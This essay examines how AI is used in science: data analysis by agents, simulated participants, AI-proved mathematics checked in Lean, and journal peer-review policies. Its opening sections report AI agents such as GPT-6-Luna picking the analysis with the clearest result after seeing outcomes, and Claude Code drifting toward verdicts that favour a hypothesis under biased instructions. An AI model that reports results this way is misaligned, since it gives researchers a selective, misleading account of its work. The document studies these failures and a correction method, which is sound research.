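The tests were sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on fresh data that also contained no real effect, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The false findings arose because the agent chose each analysis after seeing its result. Picking the best of 18 independent measurements would alone produce a false finding about 60% of the time, so GPT-6-Luna must also have searched through different subgroups or models.

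Agents don't always recognise that they are doing this. In a separate analysis of real immigration data, GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes, called this a "breadth check" in its log, and then reported the outcome with the clearest effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved better in a study of minimum wages. It declined to lead with the most striking result because it had looked at about 30 results, though it reported significant effects in most of the simulated trials.

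People select results too. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used AI to extract findings from about 100,000 political science articles, a job too large for most human teams. Fewer than 2% of the statistical papers reported only null results in their abstracts. Gao and Xiao had AI agents rerun ten published management studies with every analysis the agents judged valid. The direction of the effects mostly held up, but their significance often didn't. Five of the ten papers contained claims of robustness that their own data didn't support.

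AI does have one advantage here, which is that researchers can reset it. A person who has seen the data can't unsee them, but an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's results:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value.
2. The researchers run the agent's code on many random subsets of the data, and separate the subsets where the result looks at least as strong as the original from the rest.
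3. They give each subset to a fresh copy of the agent and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. If it chooses that analysis more often when the result looks strong, they raise the p-value accordingly.

In the immigration example, fresh copies chose the original analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets and on 32 of 500 others. The correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. In the simulated trials, it reduced GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%.

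That took 640 extra runs of the agent for each finding, and the correction also makes real effects harder to detect. With 240 extra runs, the corrected test detected a moderate real effect in 50% of simulated trials, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. The correction also assumes that the researcher's instructions don't depend on the results. A researcher who keeps asking the agent for another analysis is making selections that nobody can replay.

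A researcher who knows the question should therefore choose the main test before the agent sees the data. If several tests are defensible, the agent can run them all and report the full range of results. Gao and Xiao did this for tens of dollars per paper. The researcher still has to explain the choice that matters most. If nobody on the team can say whether the question was about dollars or shares, the team has let AI choose its question.

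### How much evidence is enough?

An agent can get the numbers right and still draw the wrong conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each of their agents 20 times on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in two runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When told to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 runs, although its estimates as a whole had barely changed. For Codex, the number of runs reaching that conclusion rose only from three to five.

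Claude Code rarely lowered its standard of evidence openly and more often stated no standard at all. Under the biased instructions, 12 of its 20 plans had no explicit rule for reaching a verdict, and at least ten of those runs ended by supporting the hypothesis. Human researchers' conclusions don't follow directly from their results either. Among 73 teams that had tested the same hypothesis, the share of each team's results that supported it explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

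The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that no standard of evidence is free of values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

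Suppose the evidence gives a probability p that a drug is dangerous. Wrongly calling it safe would cost A, and wrongly calling it unsafe would cost B. Calling it safe has the lower expected cost when

p × A < (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p < B / (A + B).

| Drug | A | B | Call it safe if the probability of danger is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A headache pill with good alternatives | 99 | 1 | 1% |
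| An arthritis drug for patients whom nothing else has helped | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| The only treatment for a fatal cancer | 1 | 1 | 50% |

If the probability of danger is 4%, the same evidence is too weak to call the headache pill safe but strong enough for the other two drugs. More data could change the 4%, but it can't set A and B, as with the strokes and bleeds in the blood-thinner trial. The usual 5% significance threshold doesn't avoid the problem, because it applies the same standard however much harm a mistake would do.

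Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who wants to give it to children needs more assurance than a vet who wants to give it to animals, so a single verdict of "safe" can't suit them both. If scientists report a probability instead, each can decide whether the batch is safe enough for their purpose.

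Rudner had anticipated this view and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has still accepted the claim that 4% is the right figure. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief means accepting a further hypothesis about it. Whoever is right, someone has to decide when the analysis is good enough to report.

The two views suggest different rules for delegation. On Jeffrey's view, AI could do the entire analysis and report a probability, and the people who bear the consequences would then decide. The AI's probabilities would have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 4% of the drugs it gives a 4% chance of being dangerous turn out to be dangerous. On Rudner's view, an AI system that answers "safe" has in effect used some ratio of A to B, even if nobody chose it. People can still delegate the verdict, but only after setting the ratio themselves.

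Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive, and it would have avoided the problem with Claude Code's verdicts, since its estimates were much more stable than its verdicts. But AI's numbers aren't always neutral, as the simulated job-support trials showed. A p-value also isn't the probability Jeffrey had in mind, because it measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, not how likely an effect is. A drug label or a paper's abstract also usually has to state a conclusion.

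Following Rudner is therefore safer whenever someone will act on a verdict. Before the analysis, the people responsible should write down what result would count as support and why that standard suits how serious an error would be. AI can then apply the rule. This also preserves much of what Branas and Levine want when they reserve the final judgment on the evidence for humans. The rule won't cover results that nobody anticipated when writing it, such as a drug that is safe overall but harms patients with kidney disease. A person has to judge such results, preferably before reading AI's interpretation, which could influence their own.

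### Simulated participants

Some researchers want AI to supply the data as well, by answering in place of human participants. Messeri describes their reasoning in Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), the transcript of a panel discussion. They have a language model play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another, and find that it behaves much like people. They then conclude that it can stand in for people in other studies.

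Messeri thinks this proves less than it seems to. Over several decades, experimental psychologists have made their participants easier to control, first with devices such as chin rests, then by having them point and click at a computer, and later by recruiting them online. A language model can imitate someone who answers short questions on a screen, but people do many other things that psychologists might want to study.

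Kristin Branson, a machine-learning researcher on the same panel, explains that a method's success on a hundred similar problems is a good reason to trust it on the next one, but it is hard to say which scientific problems count as similar. A model that reproduces famous experiments may have been trained on descriptions of them, and a new experiment is most interesting when nobody knows how people will respond.

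Simulated participants are useful for finding a confusing question in a draft survey, because a mistake there does little harm and real respondents will soon reveal it. They are much weaker evidence for a claim about what people think or do. To support such a claim, someone would have to test the model against real people on closely related questions, which would use up much of the saving. Recruiting people online doesn't entirely solve the problem, because some survey respondents now let AI write their answers, as Davidson notes.

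### When interpretation is the method

In 2025 more than 400 qualitative researchers signed *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, a statement by Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and colleagues. In reflexive analysis, researchers treat their own background and their relationship with participants as part of interpreting the data. Two nurses who study interviews with dying patients may find different themes, and the difference is not an error to correct.

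The signatories gave three main reasons. They argued that generative AI can't make meaning, because it predicts text statistically; that qualitative research should remain a practice by and about people; and that AI harms the environment and exploits workers, especially in poorer countries.

These reasons support different rules. The harms are a reason to limit AI in every kind of research, and they would shrink if companies used cleaner energy and paid workers properly. The claim about meaning is hard to test, because looking at interview themes won't settle whether AI understands anything. The claim about human practice is the most durable, and resembles Heidari and Mohseni's point about ethnography. If the researcher's own response is part of the method, AI can't supply it, however good its themes are.

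Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues replied in *Beyond Binary Positions* (2025) that researchers shouldn't have to choose between embracing AI and rejecting it. They want researchers to be able to use AI critically and reflexively while remaining responsible for the interpretation. A nurse might, for example, read all the interviews, write an interpretation, and then ask AI for passages that contradict it.

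The reply is convincing about help of this kind, because the nurse still does the interpreting and may notice more of their own assumptions. It is less convincing as a defence of delegating interpretation to AI. A team that has AI find the themes and then approves them may produce a useful summary, but it shouldn't call the work reflexive analysis, and an editor could reasonably ask it to use another name.

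The statement also leaves out much qualitative work. In some studies, several people sort interview passages using a fixed list of categories, then measure how often they agree. AI can sort passages alongside them using the same list, and the team can check its work much as the urban heat researchers checked its screening. Reflexive analysis has no such list to check against, because its users don't believe there is a single correct reading.

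## Mathematical results that no human yet understands

The worry that an AI's answer might be wrong, which comes first when delegating a data analysis, is disappearing in mathematics. AI systems now settle problems that specialists worked on for decades, and software can check the proofs line by line. Most of the temporary reasons for keeping proof-finding human therefore no longer apply. The remaining questions are whether it matters that people understand a theorem and who decides which theorems are worth proving.

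### What a proof checker establishes

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof. A small program checks that every step follows from the definitions, previously checked theorems, or a few standard axioms. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow its strategy. A theorem that passes is more certain than most of what mathematicians publish. When OpenAI had its AI-written proofs put into Lean in 2026, the process exposed a handful of mistakes in the existing literature and none by the model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

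Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone enters it in Lean but leaves out the word "positive", Lean will accept a disproof, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The disproof is valid, but it doesn't refute Fermat's theorem. Definitions can also mislead. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers makes 2 − 3 equal 0, so a formula containing subtraction may not mean what a reader expects.

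Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. This is much less work than checking the proof, since the statement may take a page and the proof hundreds. AI can help by pointing out mismatches, but mathematicians are the authority on what they meant by a conjecture.

### Two releases by OpenAI

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 377 open problems in 722 papers, all written by an internal model. Quanta Magazine reports that a person had edited only one of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it failed on roughly nine in ten. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing behind an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

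*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, 63% of them fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples. The rest are mostly general proofs, which usually contain more that others can reuse. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

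In six papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that is topologically the same as the ordinary sphere is also smoothly the same. Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous map takes one to the other and a continuous map takes it back. They are smoothly the same if both maps can also be smooth, with no kinks or vertical tangents. An exception to the conjecture is called an exotic sphere.

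GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to show why it is hard to prove that a sphere is exotic. The function maps the number line to itself smoothly, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero, so it isn't smooth there. That doesn't make the line exotic, because another map, which leaves every point where it is, is smooth in both directions. A proof that a sphere is exotic has to rule out every such map to the ordinary sphere. It can do this with an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that are smoothly the same.

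The lead paper uses an invariant based on Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots. The Lean proof instead counts nonabelian monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics. Lean has therefore confirmed that at least one exotic sphere exists, but it hasn't checked the lead paper's argument, or the claims that there are infinitely many such spheres and that a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant has a particular value. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts the papers at about 465 pages and notes OpenAI's warning that the parts not yet formalised may have problems.

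### The four-colour theorem raised the same question

Mathematicians had this argument before, over Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had gone through the whole proof and seen that it worked. People accepted it partly because they trusted a machine, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. He argued that if this was a proof, then mathematicians had accepted something like experimental evidence.

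Better checking has dealt with much of the worry about relying on a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the whole proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. People still have to trust a machine, but they now trust a small, general-purpose program tested on thousands of other proofs, instead of code written for one theorem. The check did not show why four colours are enough.

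In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston attributed the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem mainly to a wish to understand the proof, rather than to doubt that the theorem was true. He replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with how they advance human understanding of mathematics. Collas (2026) takes up the same question for AI in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

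Thurston also described an episode that seems very similar to the present one, though it involved no machine. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject and steer students away from it because they thought he was solving all its good problems. Thurston believed that plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were hard to absorb for anyone who didn't already share the background. In later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people the ideas, and that subject grew. This is one person's recollection of two fields, but it suggests that fast results can drive mathematicians out of a field even when people produce the proofs and every proof is correct, and that explaining the results helps.

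### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni use Thurston's point to classify findings. A verified finding is one that people have checked for correctness by methods their field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the research community can also explain, defend and contest. Even checking a proof by hand doesn't guarantee understanding, since a mathematician can confirm each line without learning why the theorem holds.

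Understanding an AI-proved theorem means identifying the key ideas, criticising the argument, reproducing it without the machine and extending its methods to new problems.

Their four rules for managing the gap are easiest to follow on a single theorem. Take the statement that an exotic four-dimensional sphere exists.

- Labelling: a paper that reports an AI-found result has to state whether any human can explain why it holds. Specialists had only begun to examine the exotic sphere when GeekRadar reported on it on 5 December, so its label would be "verified, not yet understood". The claim of infinitely many exotic spheres would not even get the first half of that label, because Lean hasn't checked it.
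- Dependence: an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands has to disclose this. Suppose a topologist uses the exotic sphere to build an unexpected smooth version of some other space. The new paper may be entirely human and well explained, but readers should learn that one of its foundations is not.
- Building understanding: turning a verified finding into an understood one counts as research, which funders should pay for and universities should credit. Here that might mean a year-long seminar on the monopole argument, or a shorter proof that a graduate student could learn.
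- Priority: the results to explain first are those where a mistake would do serious or lasting damage, those that support a lot of other work, and those that affect people's choices about what to pursue. Nothing dangerous rests on the exotic sphere, but much of four-dimensional topology may come to, so it ranks high on the second ground. A theorem guaranteeing that the software in a train's brakes can't fail would come before it.

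Labelling results as the rules require is easy, but working through them takes far longer. If a seminar needs three months to work through one result, the October release alone would take one seminar 94 years, or a hundred seminars about one year. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin told Quanta Magazine that there is no hurry and that mathematicians will get through it all. That is reasonable for one release but less reassuring if releases keep arriving faster than people can study them, and the next major one came within two months.

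Someone also has to award the label. An author's assurance is weak evidence because people easily overestimate what they understand. A better test is to have the author explain the proof to specialists who can interrupt. The STOC 2027 conference has moved toward this by requiring a video in which an author explains the work.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had started to organise before the largest results arrived. In September 2025, about 60 researchers and policymakers met in Leiden, in the Netherlands, to discuss how AI was affecting mathematics (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). Sixteen academics then drafted a statement and published it on 2 June 2026 (Wadham College, 2026, *The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is published*). More than 130 people had signed it by then, and the International Mathematical Union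 endorsed it.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* starts from the values that a proof should convey why its conclusion is true as well as make it certain, that named authors should take credit and responsibility, and that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to follow an argument. It describes AI as a threat to each of these values and warns that formal proofs can mislead too, because translating between human concepts and computer code is difficult.

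The declaration leaves mathematicians free to choose whether and how to use AI. According to Sloman, its main requests include disclosure of AI use, peer review of all papers, and public funding and legal help to put universities on a more equal footing with companies. The Next Web reports that it also calls on governments to oversee the industry more closely and pay for public computing. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who praised the declaration, goes further in his own work. In a statement published by the University of Edinburgh, he says he thinks about mathematics without AI and avoids AI-written text as far as possible.

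Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the drafters never address whether mathematicians should reject a formally verified proof that no human understands, or what role it should play if they don't. The objection is fair, because such proofs were about to become the central case. Under Heidari and Mohseni's rules, mathematicians would use the theorem, label it, and work on explaining it.

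### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published their own declaration. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions among the signatories, who felt they had no time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden text. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

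The medallists argue that AI companies treat open problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians treat solving them as a means to insight. They fear that producing true-or-false answers in bulk could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the declaration, they complain that companies rush to announce solutions and leave too little time to write them up properly, pick out the new ideas and cite the people whose work they used. The medallists think that even a correct and original idea from an AI system comes to life only when mathematicians develop it and connect it to the rest of the subject.

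Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but didn't sign. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Gowers places himself among those whose temperament the declaration seems to call wrong. OpenAI has given him free access to its models but has not paid him.

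People who want understanding for its own sake lose something whenever a theorem comes without an explanation, however good AI gets, but those who want it as a tool for solving problems have less reason to insist on it once AI can solve the problems without it. A learned society that defines the aim of mathematics as understanding is taking a side in an old disagreement among its members, and it should say so.

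Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two sharper replies. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, finds it naive to complain that companies have commercial aims. Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than output, but points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding output, and that the medallists missed a chance to demand a change. This criticism is hard to answer, because a department that hires mathematicians by counting their theorems can't easily object to a machine that produces theorems.

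Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the standards of proof have always shifted. No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. Nguyen sees verified machine proofs as more tools for them to build with. The comparison works less well for understanding a theorem than for using one, because a reader could at least find a person to ask about each part of the classification.

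### What OpenAI did in response

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was working with an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on how to review and communicate its results. For the October release, OpenAI drew on the group's advice, set up procedures for corrections and citations, published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI.

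The advisers had also recommended that the company share its results without waiting to formalise the rest, Quanta Magazine reports. So mathematicians gave OpenAI conflicting advice about how soon to release its results. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University thinks releasing them was generally right because secrecy is against the spirit of mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, has warned that companies are harvesting solutions in a way that leaves whole fields less fertile. The Association for Human Mathematics, a new group of concerned mathematicians, condemned the release because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thinks companies should behave better but has little patience with that argument. He imagines G. H. Hardy objecting that nobody had asked the self-taught Ramanujan for his identities.

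Heidari and Mohseni offer a standard for companies, which aren't bound by the norms of science in the way researchers are. By their standard, companies support human understanding when they release results openly with machine-checkable proofs and pay for the work of understanding them, and undermine it when they release results faster than anyone can examine them. The October release did both. OpenAI also promised better exposition in future, but described the December papers as raw, unpolished research material. There is some evidence that mathematicians can take up such results when they come one at a time. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's AI-generated disproof in May of a conjecture by Erdős had inspired further work by August.

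### Is a theorem progress if nobody understands it?

The philosopher Alexander Bird argues in *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007) that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. On that view, the exotic sphere already counts as progress because people now know that it exists, even though nobody can yet explain why. Finnur Dellsén replied in 2016 that science progresses by increasing understanding, which people can lack even when they have the knowledge. Heidari and Mohseni follow Dellsén and call an unexplained AI result only potential progress.

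This dispute affects how a funder with a fixed budget should choose between paying for the next 300 theorems and paying people to explain the last 300. Bird's account gives less reason to choose the explanations. His view seems right for results that people mainly use. One of the October results is a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, and people could use it without knowing why it is faster. However, Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon, and he knows of no direct practical use for any of the others. If a theorem has no direct use, most of its value lies in the ideas that other people can take from its proof, so Dellsén's view fits better.

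Outside mathematics, the same gap can do harm. According to Heidari and Mohseni's summary, *After Science* (James Evans and Eamon Duede, Science, 2025) argues that AI lets people control nature faster than they understand it. A verified theorem can't be wrong in the way a drug can, but people can still misapply it. Suppose AI proves that a control system will keep a power grid stable as long as demand never jumps by more than 5% in a second. Engineers can read that condition in the theorem's statement, but to know whether a 6% jump would cause a flicker or a blackout, they need to understand the condition's role in the proof.

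They could ask the AI for a second theorem about 6%, but first they would have to realise that the question was worth asking. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, mainly because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. This is too strong as a universal rule, since doctors have long used unexplained anaesthetics, but it is more convincing about new uses. Aaronson similarly expects that mathematicians who understood the October papers would find new uses for them, some practical.

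Aaronson adds the condition that people don't also hand the work of understanding and applying the ideas to AI. If AI could notice the risk at 6%, prove the second theorem and redesign the controller, the engineers would no longer need their understanding to keep the power on, but they would still need it to judge whether the redesign served the people on the grid, and to object if it didn't.

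## Reviewing papers for journals and conferences

When a theorem reaches a journal with a Lean proof attached, the referees can skip the question of whether it is true and ask whether it is interesting and whether anyone can follow the argument. Hardly any papers outside mathematics arrive in that state. If the tomato group submitted a paper, its referees and editor would have several different jobs to do:

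- Mechanical checks. Do the references exist? Does the number of seedlings in the methods match the number in the results table?
- Assessment of methods. Did the treated plants stand in the cooler half of the greenhouse, and could that explain why they survived?
- Judgment of importance. Does the finding matter to growers or biologists, and is it new enough for this journal?
- The written report, which explains the assessment to the authors and the editor.
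- The decision to accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes.

Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, would give verification to software and leave judgment to people. Assessing a paper's methods involves both. If the treated plants in an experiment stood in the shade, noticing this is verification, but deciding whether it invalidates the conclusion or only belongs among the limitations takes judgment about how much evidence is enough.

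### What current rules allow

Journals give referees much less freedom to use AI than they give authors. Hoch writes in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* that publishers generally let authors use generative AI, with some caveats, but keep "tight reins" on it in peer review. The ACM, a large computing society, no longer requires authors to disclose that AI helped write a paper, according to Dougherty and Kiesler.

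Four policies from 2026 show the range of rules. Elsevier revised its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June. The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science set out its position in October in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (BJPS, 2026). Later that month, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) explained the new rules at PREreview, a website where people publish reviews of preprints. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) introduced that journal's update on 2 December, though the rules themselves are in PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* and apply to all its journals.

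| Part of the review | PLOS | Elsevier | BJPS | PREreview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks | Staff use AI for "submission checks, screening, and integrity investigations" | Staff use AI to check completeness and integrity; editors have in-house tools for finding referees and duplicate submissions | Referees may use AI for "checking quotations in manuscripts" | Reviewers must declare any AI review of a preprint "or any part thereof" |
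| Methods | Referees and editors should not use AI to "summarize or evaluate submission content" | "AI tools cannot replace a reviewer's critical thinking or independent evaluation" | Referees may use AI to remind themselves of published positions | Reviewers "should never feed an entire research object to AI" for a review |
| Importance | Same rule as for methods | Same rule as for methods | No separate rule | Same rule as for methods |
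| Report | AI may translate or copyedit a referee's own comments if they reveal nothing confidential | AI may improve language and structure, with disclosure | "Referees/editors should never use AI for formulating a report" | "All reviews should be authored by people"; reviews with declared AI use carry a label |
| Decision | AI tools cannot serve as "decision-issuing editors" | Editorial evaluation implies "responsibilities that can only be attributed to humans" | The ban on AI-formulated reports covers editors | PREreview doesn't accept or reject papers |

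None of the four has a separate rule for judging a paper's importance. A referee who wants to use AI to check a statistical model for mistakes therefore faces much the same restriction as one who wants to use it to assess whether the paper is worth publishing.

The policies differ most on AI help with wording. Elsevier lets referees use AI to reorganise a report they have written. BJPS strongly discourages even that, because editors read signals in a report's tone and authors would rather have the referee's own words. This rule is hardest on referees who write in a second language. Sansing doesn't require reviewers to declare occasional AI polishing, since a declaration could prejudice readers against second-language writers.

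Book publishers disagree too. University of Chicago Press forbids reviewers to use AI to assess a manuscript or write the report. At University of California Press, using AI to compose the report is "strictly prohibited", but reviewers may use it to help evaluate the manuscript's claims if they declare it and don't upload the manuscript. That seems backwards if the press wants an expert's judgment, because the wording is the part an expert can most safely leave to AI.

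Some of the rules are hard to follow as written. BJPS forbids referees to share any portion of a manuscript with AI but allows them to check its quotations with AI, which works only if they paste in only the quoted words. Sansing says reviewers should never ask AI to review a whole preprint, then lists asking AI to review a preprint among the uses they must declare. PREreview's penalties are clearer. A review with declared AI use goes into the public domain, and PREreview doesn't add it to the reviewer's ORCID record, the online profile that lists a researcher's work. This removes most of the reward for mass-producing reviews without anyone having to judge each review's quality.

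The most widely signed statement is also the least specific. Seven university presses, led by Cambridge and Bristol, launched the University Press Charter in November 2026, and 138 publishers from 31 countries had signed it when *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement of University Press Charter* (Association of University Presses, 2026) appeared. On AI, the signatories commit to "developing responsible approaches". The launch release, *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (Society for Scholarly Publishing, 2026), also describes this as "keeping human judgment at the center of AI".

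A press could claim to honour that commitment whether it banned AI from peer review or had AI draft every report for an editor to approve. The charter's promise of fair recognition for refereeing may matter more. *Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing* (Albanese, 2026) includes a statement from Mandy Hill of Cambridge University Press, who worries that papers are multiplying while some publishers neglect rigorous review. Recognition might attract some of the willing referees that rigorous review needs.

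### A private model answers the confidentiality argument

Publishers usually give two reasons together for these restrictions, although the reasons support different rules. The first is confidentiality. A referee who pastes an unpublished paper into a public chatbot gives it to a company that may train its models on it, and the authors' idea could later reach a competitor.

*AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the November policy of the medical journals JCI and JCI Insight, cites two recent disputes to show how uneasy researchers are. A mathematician alleged that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution may have exploited input from their group, and a computational biologist who had long used Claude questioned the basis of an enzyme discovery by Anthropic. Both companies deny it. The disputes are evidence of distrust, which editors have to take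 seriously, but they don't prove that a model leaked anyone's work.

A model that doesn't store its input or train on it would remove most of the risk, but Elsevier still won't let referees upload manuscripts to one, because doing so shares them with a third party. Jackson and colleagues also reject models that run on the referee's own computer. The journal can't verify which model a referee used, and the manuscript might influence what the tool later produces for the referee's own research.

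These are good objections to tools that referees choose for themselves, but they are much weaker against a model that the publisher runs inside its own submission system and wipes after each paper. Publishers already act on this distinction. PLOS reserves the right to upload unpublished papers to tools it has vetted, and JCI's editors run some manuscripts through an AI image checker called Proofig. Panda (2026), in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, quotes Elsevier's head of AI policy for journals as saying the company is "actively working on integrating AI capabilities" into its editorial systems to support reviewers.

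The opinion piece *Zero Risk Is Impossible*, written from a referee's point of view, questions the ban on uploads. Its title makes a fair point, because human review also puts confidentiality at risk. A referee who reads a rival's unpublished result can't forget it before going back to the laboratory, and authors accept this because they want the review. The relevant question is how much risk a private model adds.

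PREreview's reviewers work on preprints, which anyone can already read, so secrecy can't be the reason for wanting people to write the reviews. Sansing still objects to feeding preprints to AI without the authors' consent. An editor who defends a ban on AI only on grounds of confidentiality will probably lose the argument once the publisher installs a private AI system.

### The argument from judgment among peers

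The other reason is that authors and editors want the judgment of a peer. PLOS holds that assessing submissions "must fundamentally be done by humans". In "AI, peer review and the human activity of science" (*Nature*, 2025), Bergstrom and Bak-Coleman argue that something important is lost when researchers cede their scientific judgment to machines. Routledge cites them in the PLOS Medicine editorial.

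There are several arguments against using AI to review papers, and better AI would affect them differently. Jackson and colleagues tell their referees that no AI tool can replace a referee's experience and expertise. Elsevier warns that AI may reach incorrect, incomplete or biased conclusions. Both claims are about what AI can do, so experiments can test them, and they may not hold for later systems.

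Jackson and colleagues also make a point that holds however good chatbots are. If the editors wanted an AI review, they write, "we could do this on our own". An editor who asks two experts for reports and unknowingly receives two chatbot outputs has waited weeks for something that takes minutes. Worse, the editor now believes that two experts have read the paper. This is a reason for referees not to pass off AI's opinion as their own, but it leaves the journal free to commission an AI review openly.

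BJPS bases its policy on the view that philosophy is conducted "by persons, for persons" and aims at understanding as well as truths. In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, referees are often the first people outside the research team who try to explain a finding and contest it. If AI does all the refereeing, a paper can enter the literature before any outsider has understood it. Readers may make up for that later if the paper is prominent, but an ordinary paper's referees may be the only outsiders who ever read it closely.

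The direction test also applies when editors and referees judge a paper's importance. They influence what a field works on, because researchers learn what gets published and plan accordingly. Nobody elected them, but they belong to the field, and its members can argue with them or replace them.

Real peer review often falls short of this picture. Many referees are anonymous, so authors can't easily hold them to account, and Dougherty and Kiesler point out that hardly anyone reviews the reviews. A referee who skims a paper and writes three dismissive lines contributes little to collective understanding. The argument supports keeping human referees who read carefully, which requires more than keeping AI out.

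### Too many papers and inconsistent verdicts

Careful reviewers are scarce. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that submissions to ICLR grew by 47% in 2024 and by another 61% in 2025, to 11,603 papers with about four reviews each. It cites a survey of 11,800 researchers in which 98% considered peer review essential but only 55.4% were satisfied with the reviews they received.

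Some referees already have AI write their reviews without permission. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, that AI entirely wrote about 21% of the official reviews for ICLR 2026. Detectors make mistakes, so the true share could be quite different. But if the estimate is close, a conference that forbids AI reviews will still receive them, unlabeled and from whatever tool each referee uses.

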